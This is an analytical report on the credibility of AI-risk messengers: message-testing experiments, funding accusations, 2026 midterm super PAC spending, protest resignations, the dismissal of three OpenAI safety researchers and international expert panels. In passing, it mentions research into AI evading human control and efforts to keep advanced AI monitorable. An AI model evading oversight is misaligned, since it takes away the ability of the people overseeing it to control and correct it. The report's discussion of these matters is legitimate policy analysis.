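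### Experiments on who delivers the message

People's statements about whom they trust may not predict whom they believe, as the interviews with jurors showed. A better test would give people the same warning about AI and vary the speaker or the speaker's funder. Most of the recent experiments on communicating AI risk have varied the message instead. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025) tested different themes on 1,063 people. Warnings about extinction did worst, and concrete messages about jobs and children did best.

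Campaigners have run less formal tests. Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) describes focus groups in July and August 2026, in which conservative and liberal men and women recorded their reactions to messages as they heard them. The most effective case for guardrails began with present problems, such as jobs and harm to children, then moved to the Hugging Face break-in and finally to future catastrophe. This result shows how to order an argument, but not whether listeners would care who was paying the speaker.

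One large American experiment in 2025 presented information about AI's environmental impact as coming from either a scientist or a journalist. Energy and water use are very different risks from loss of control, and the experiment did not vary funding. No experiment from 2025 or 2026 seems to have compared people who were told who funds an expert on catastrophic AI risk with people who were not.

The closest evidence on labels comes from *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects* (2025). About 1,600 Americans read a message about a public policy. The researchers told some that an expert AI model had written it, told others that a policy expert had, and did not tell the rest who wrote it. Support for the policies rose by nearly ten percentage points on average, and the labels made no significant difference to that increase. The researchers had chosen policies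 on which people had weak opinions, which should have made an effect easier to find. But the policy expert label named no employer that could make readers suspicious, and the messages did not concern AI risk.

Predictions about the effects of funding therefore have to come from the medical, news-reading and mock-jury experiments, in which payment sometimes lowered trust but often made no difference. Eom, a researcher quoted in an Australian National University article, argues that money from technology companies can make research look financially motivated, and that trust in such research is likely to split along political lines when the company is involved in politics. If that is right, the effect of a funding disclosure about AI would depend on the reader's party as well as the funder.

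Testing this would take a large sample. If 50 percent of people believe an expert with no stated funder and 45 percent believe the same expert after a disclosure, an experiment needs about 1,560 people in each group to have an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference. A design with two messages (a warning and a reassurance) and three disclosures (none, an AI company and a safety donor) has six groups and needs about 9,400 people. That is expensive but possible, since other experiments on AI-risk messages have had more participants.

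### Accusations of interest

Each side in the debate accuses the other of speaking for money. Kayser-Bril (2026), head of journalism at AlgorithmWatch, a nonprofit that investigates automated systems, accuses the companies in *How “existential risk” became the AI industry’s most successful strategy*. He recalls that cigarette executives met in New York in December 1953 and decided to ask for more research instead of fighting the evidence directly. He argues that the AI industry has done something "radically different" by flooding public debate with possible future risks when it faces unfavourable evidence and the threat of regulation.

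Researchers have tested part of this idea, the fear that talk of extinction distracts people from present harms. In three experiments with 10,800 participants in total, reading about existential risk did not make people less concerned about immediate problems such as bias, according to Neuroscience News. The experiments did not include legislators, and the strategy could still work on them because they have limited time for hearings and bills.

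The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen made a related accusation in his 2023 essay *Why AI Will Save the World*, but aimed it at safety experts as well. He used the phrase "Baptists and bootleggers", which the economist Bruce Yandle coined in 1983, and illustrated it with Prohibition in the US, when Baptists sincerely wanted alcohol banned and bootleggers profited from the ban. Andreessen cast the chief executives who ask for regulation as bootleggers, and wrote that professional AI safety experts are "paid to be doomers".

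The documents support part of his complaint. Coefficient Giving dominates safety funding, and the Future of Life Institute owes most of its wealth to a single gift in 2021, when Vitalik Buterin, a founder of the cryptocurrency Ethereum, gave it tokens that it valued at about $665 million. A gift that large frees an organisation from having to please donors every year, but it also means that one person's judgement strongly influenced how prominent the organisation would be in public debate.

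The opposite accusation is that people who play down the danger work for developers or investors. The Future of Life Institute writes that many of the leading companies "actively hamper efforts to create any meaningful guardrails". Andreessen's firm, Andreessen Horowitz, invests heavily in AI. LeCun worked for Meta for over a decade, then left to found AMI Labs, which raised about $1 billion in 2026. Its founding idea is that today's language models will not lead to human-level intelligence, which is also one of his reasons for not fearing them. He held that view for years before he founded the company, so it probably attracted his investors' money rather than resulting from it.

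Both accusations can be accurate about the money, but neither shows how dangerous AI is. Campaign spending is a partial test of the donors' sincerity because it shows which rules they oppose when their own money is at stake.

### Money in the 2026 midterms

Leading the Future is the largest network of AI super PACs. Its main backers include OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and Andreessen Horowitz. *What AI companies want for their midterm millions* (Stan, 2026) describes the industry's super PACs as trying to block state AI rules and punish lawmakers who push them. The main rival network, Public First, supports candidates who favour safeguards. Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First's nonprofit arm in February 2026, so both networks have money from people or companies that build advanced AI.

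Sledge (2026), in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms*, analysed election-commission records for The Intercept. Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026), which summarises that analysis, reports that the two networks spent $50.7 million in the primaries. They spent about 42 percent of it, $21.3 million, supporting or opposing one candidate, Alex Bores, a New York legislator who had written a state bill to regulate AI. He lost in June, but said the spending had drawn attention to the issue. Some of the advertising against him concerned his former employer Palantir's work for immigration authorities, which had no bearing on whether he was right about AI.

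Leading the Future was more cautious afterwards. By 26 October it had spent $7.4 million on general election races, and its network had recently reported $34 million in cash. Only 5 percent of AI super PACs' direct spending had gone to contested general election races. The network had also sent more than $30 million through newly created Delaware corporations, which makes the final recipients harder to identify. A watchdog group alleges that this breaks disclosure rules.

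Most of the Republicans the AI super PACs backed went on to lose, including their biggest general election bet, in South Carolina, according to Stan (2026), in *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*. Public First called the results "a crushing blow to the AI industry’s anti-regulatory efforts", but it had an obvious interest in saying so, and Republicans lost across the country that day for many reasons. The spending is better evidence of what donors wanted than of what voters thought about AI.

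### People who gave up money or jobs

An insider who leaves a company to speak freely is no longer paid by someone with a stake in what they say. Geoffrey Hinton left Google in spring 2023, at 75, and said he could not talk freely about AI safety while the company paid him. He also said his praise of Google's conduct would be more believable once he had left. Resigning was a sacrifice, though a smaller one than it would have been for a younger scientist without his wealth or reputation.

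When Daniel Kokotajlo left OpenAI in 2024, he refused to promise silence and expected to lose shares worth about $1.7 million, most of what his family owned. That June, 13 people, most of them current or former OpenAI employees, signed an open letter about the pressure to keep quiet. The Verge's *Former OpenAI employees say whistleblower protection on AI safety is not enough* reports the signatories' claim that AI companies had retaliated against people who raised safety concerns.

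Jacob Coxon, who worked at OpenAI before joining Anthropic, resigned from Anthropic in September 2026. Common Dreams reports that he accused both companies of caring more about winning the AI race than about protecting the public. Anthropic presents itself as the safety-minded developer, so a resignation there may surprise people more than one at a company without that reputation.

Experts who give up one source of pay usually find another. Jeffrey Ladish, who quit his job as a security engineer at Anthropic in 2022, now leads Palisade Research, a nonprofit that studies how AI can evade human control and depends on donations. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) describes him on stage at a San Francisco Bay Area event about how to tell ordinary people that AI could wipe out humanity. His resignation is evidence that he was worried in 2022, but his warnings in 2026 are part of his job, just as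 reassurance is part of a company spokesman's job.

Another form of selection is that the public hears about people who resign in protest but not about those who stay. Suppose a company has 200 safety researchers. Each has a 2 percent chance of quitting in protest in a given year if the company is reasonably careful, and a 6 percent chance if it is reckless. The chance of at least one such resignation is 98 percent at the careful company and almost 100 percent at the reckless one. News that somebody has quit in protest therefore has a likelihood ratio of only 1.02, however sincere and well informed the person is.

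The number of resignations is much more informative. Twelve in a year would be about 210 times as likely at the reckless company as at the careful one. Four would be about 44 times as likely at the careful company, although four public resignations would look alarming in the news. These ratios come from invented resignation rates and assume that researchers decide independently, but one departure can prompt others. Even so, a listener who knows how many people left and how many could have left can judge the company much better than one who has watched a single moving interview.

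Employees can also speak out without leaving. By 28 July 2026, 1,134 employees of leading AI companies had signed the public statement *Pacing the Frontier*, according to a copy of the list (akrolsmir, 2026). Of these, 267 signed anonymously, which suggests that nearly a quarter thought giving their names might harm them. The other 867 took that risk while the companies were still paying them. But the list doesn't show how many employees saw the statement and declined to sign.

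### The three dismissed researchers

In October 2026 OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. The company said it had "parted ways" with them after an investigation found that they had violated clear policies on handling sensitive information (Chan, 2026, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*, Associated Press). It called this a breach of trust, denied that the dismissals were about safety concerns or speaking out, and gave no further details. The Wall Street Journal, which broke the story, reported that the case concerned alleged sharing of confidential information with an outside AI safety organisation.

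Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Fired Safety Researchers Deny Misconduct* (2026) quotes a letter to OpenAI's safety oversight groups in which the researchers deny wrongdoing. Korbak says he was told he was fired for how he had communicated with METR, the evaluator that OpenAI had brought in to investigate the Hugging Face break-in. He says talking to METR was his job. Balesni had been working with other companies on commitments to keep advanced AI possible to monitor, and the letter says he removed sensitive details from material before sharing it. He believes OpenAI fired the three for putting safety ahead of its short-term interests.

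The researchers were dismissed, whereas Hinton and Kokotajlo chose to give up their jobs in order to speak. A dismissed employee would probably deny breaking the rules whether or not they had, and a company would deny punishing safety work whether or not it had, so each side's denial is weak evidence. Forlini (2026), in *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*, describes an internal OpenAI memo as well as the company's public statement, but a memo to staff also serves the company's interest.

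Both accounts agree that the dispute involves communication with outsiders, but they differ on whether the information was sensitive and whether the researchers had permission to share it. The messages, the policy and any approval from a manager could settle much of this. In a lawsuit, the researchers could ask a court to make OpenAI produce those records, but in public debate OpenAI can decline to release them, and the researchers may not be free to publish what they have.

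The researchers also wrote that the company's communications about the firings had made former colleagues afraid to speak. If so, the silence of OpenAI's remaining staff is weaker evidence that they are not worried, because a company where worried employees keep quiet looks the same from outside as one where nobody is worried. That would be true even if OpenAI had good reason to dismiss all three.

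### International scientific panels

International panels try to give the public independent expert advice, as a court-appointed expert does for a jury. Governments agreed to commission the *International AI Safety Report* after a summit in Britain in 2023. Yoshua Bengio chairs it, and more than 100 experts contributed to the second edition in February 2026. Over 30 countries and international organisations nominated advisers. The British government provides the secretariat, but the independent experts decide what the report says.

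This arrangement stops AI companies and safety donors from choosing the authors, but whoever appoints the chair can still pick a well-known pessimist, as a judge can when appointing an expert. Before becoming chair, Bengio signed the same March 2023 pause letter as Stuart Russell, so a sceptic could have predicted Bengio's general view. Nominating advisers from many countries helps, and readers can check whether the report presents the sceptics' evidence fairly.

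The UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI is newer and more closely tied to governments. Minkara, writing for the UN's information centre in Washington, says the panel's 40 members come from universities, companies, civil society, governments and international organisations, and serve until February 2029. The General Assembly approved them by 117 votes to 2, with the United States and Paraguay against, according to Euronews' *UN creates first global AI safety panel* (2026). Ukraine supported the panel but abstained. Digital Watch's *UN General Assembly appoints experts to the Independent International Scientific Panel* reports that Ukraine was concerned about a possible conflict of interest involving an expert nominated by Russia.

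The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *Preliminary Report* (2026) describes the panel's mandate as strictly scientific and non-political, and its members as serving in a personal capacity. Tucker, Dignum and colleagues (2026) object in *The UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report* that the report does not demonstrate this independence. It names its funders (the governments of Germany, Japan and Spain and the Omidyar Network Fund) but not the amounts or conditions of their funding, and it contains no declarations of the members' interests. Tucker and colleagues call this a lack of transparency, not evidence that anyone has captured the panel.

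Other international bodies have stricter rules. The European Medicines Agency publishes a searchable database of its experts' declarations of interests, and the World Health Organization discloses members' interests ahead of meetings and reports. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) reviews declarations confidentially, but governments approve its summary for policymakers line by line. According to a Council on Foreign Relations article, governments could not agree on detailed principles for the AI panel and instead adopted a vague resolution that did not set out how the panel would make rules on matters such as conflicts of interest.

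The panel also depends on developers for evidence. In its preliminary report, it warns that companies carry out many safety assessments of their own systems. Yet Tucker and colleagues point out that the report's claims about what AI can do rest heavily on figures from developers and groups close to them. A panel member with no financial ties can still pass on results that a company has selected. Giving the panel's experts access to the models would reduce this problem more than another disclosure form would.

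Tucker and colleagues also criticise the report for presenting a broad consensus while noting only that "no member endorses every point". This wastes one of the panel's strengths, because readers can't see where a company scientist and a critic of the companies agree unless the panel shows who disagreed about what.

The critics disclose interests of their own. Dignum sat on the UN advisory body that recommended creating the panel, and Tech Policy Press, which published the article, has received money from the Omidyar Network. Both facts make the article somewhat more credible, because it criticises the panel and a project that the Omidyar Network also funds.

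There is little evidence on whether the public trusts these panels more than individual experts. In the Future of Life Institute's poll, Americans most often chose international scientific organisations to decide whether and how to develop advanced AI, with national regulators a close second. But respondents chose a general category, and many had probably never heard of either panel. No published experiment seems to have compared how people respond to the same warning from a panel, a company scientist and a campaigner. The US vote against the UN panel could also lead Americans to judge it along party lines. If people judge panels as Kahan's participants judged authors, many will decide whether the UN panel is expert based on what it concludes.
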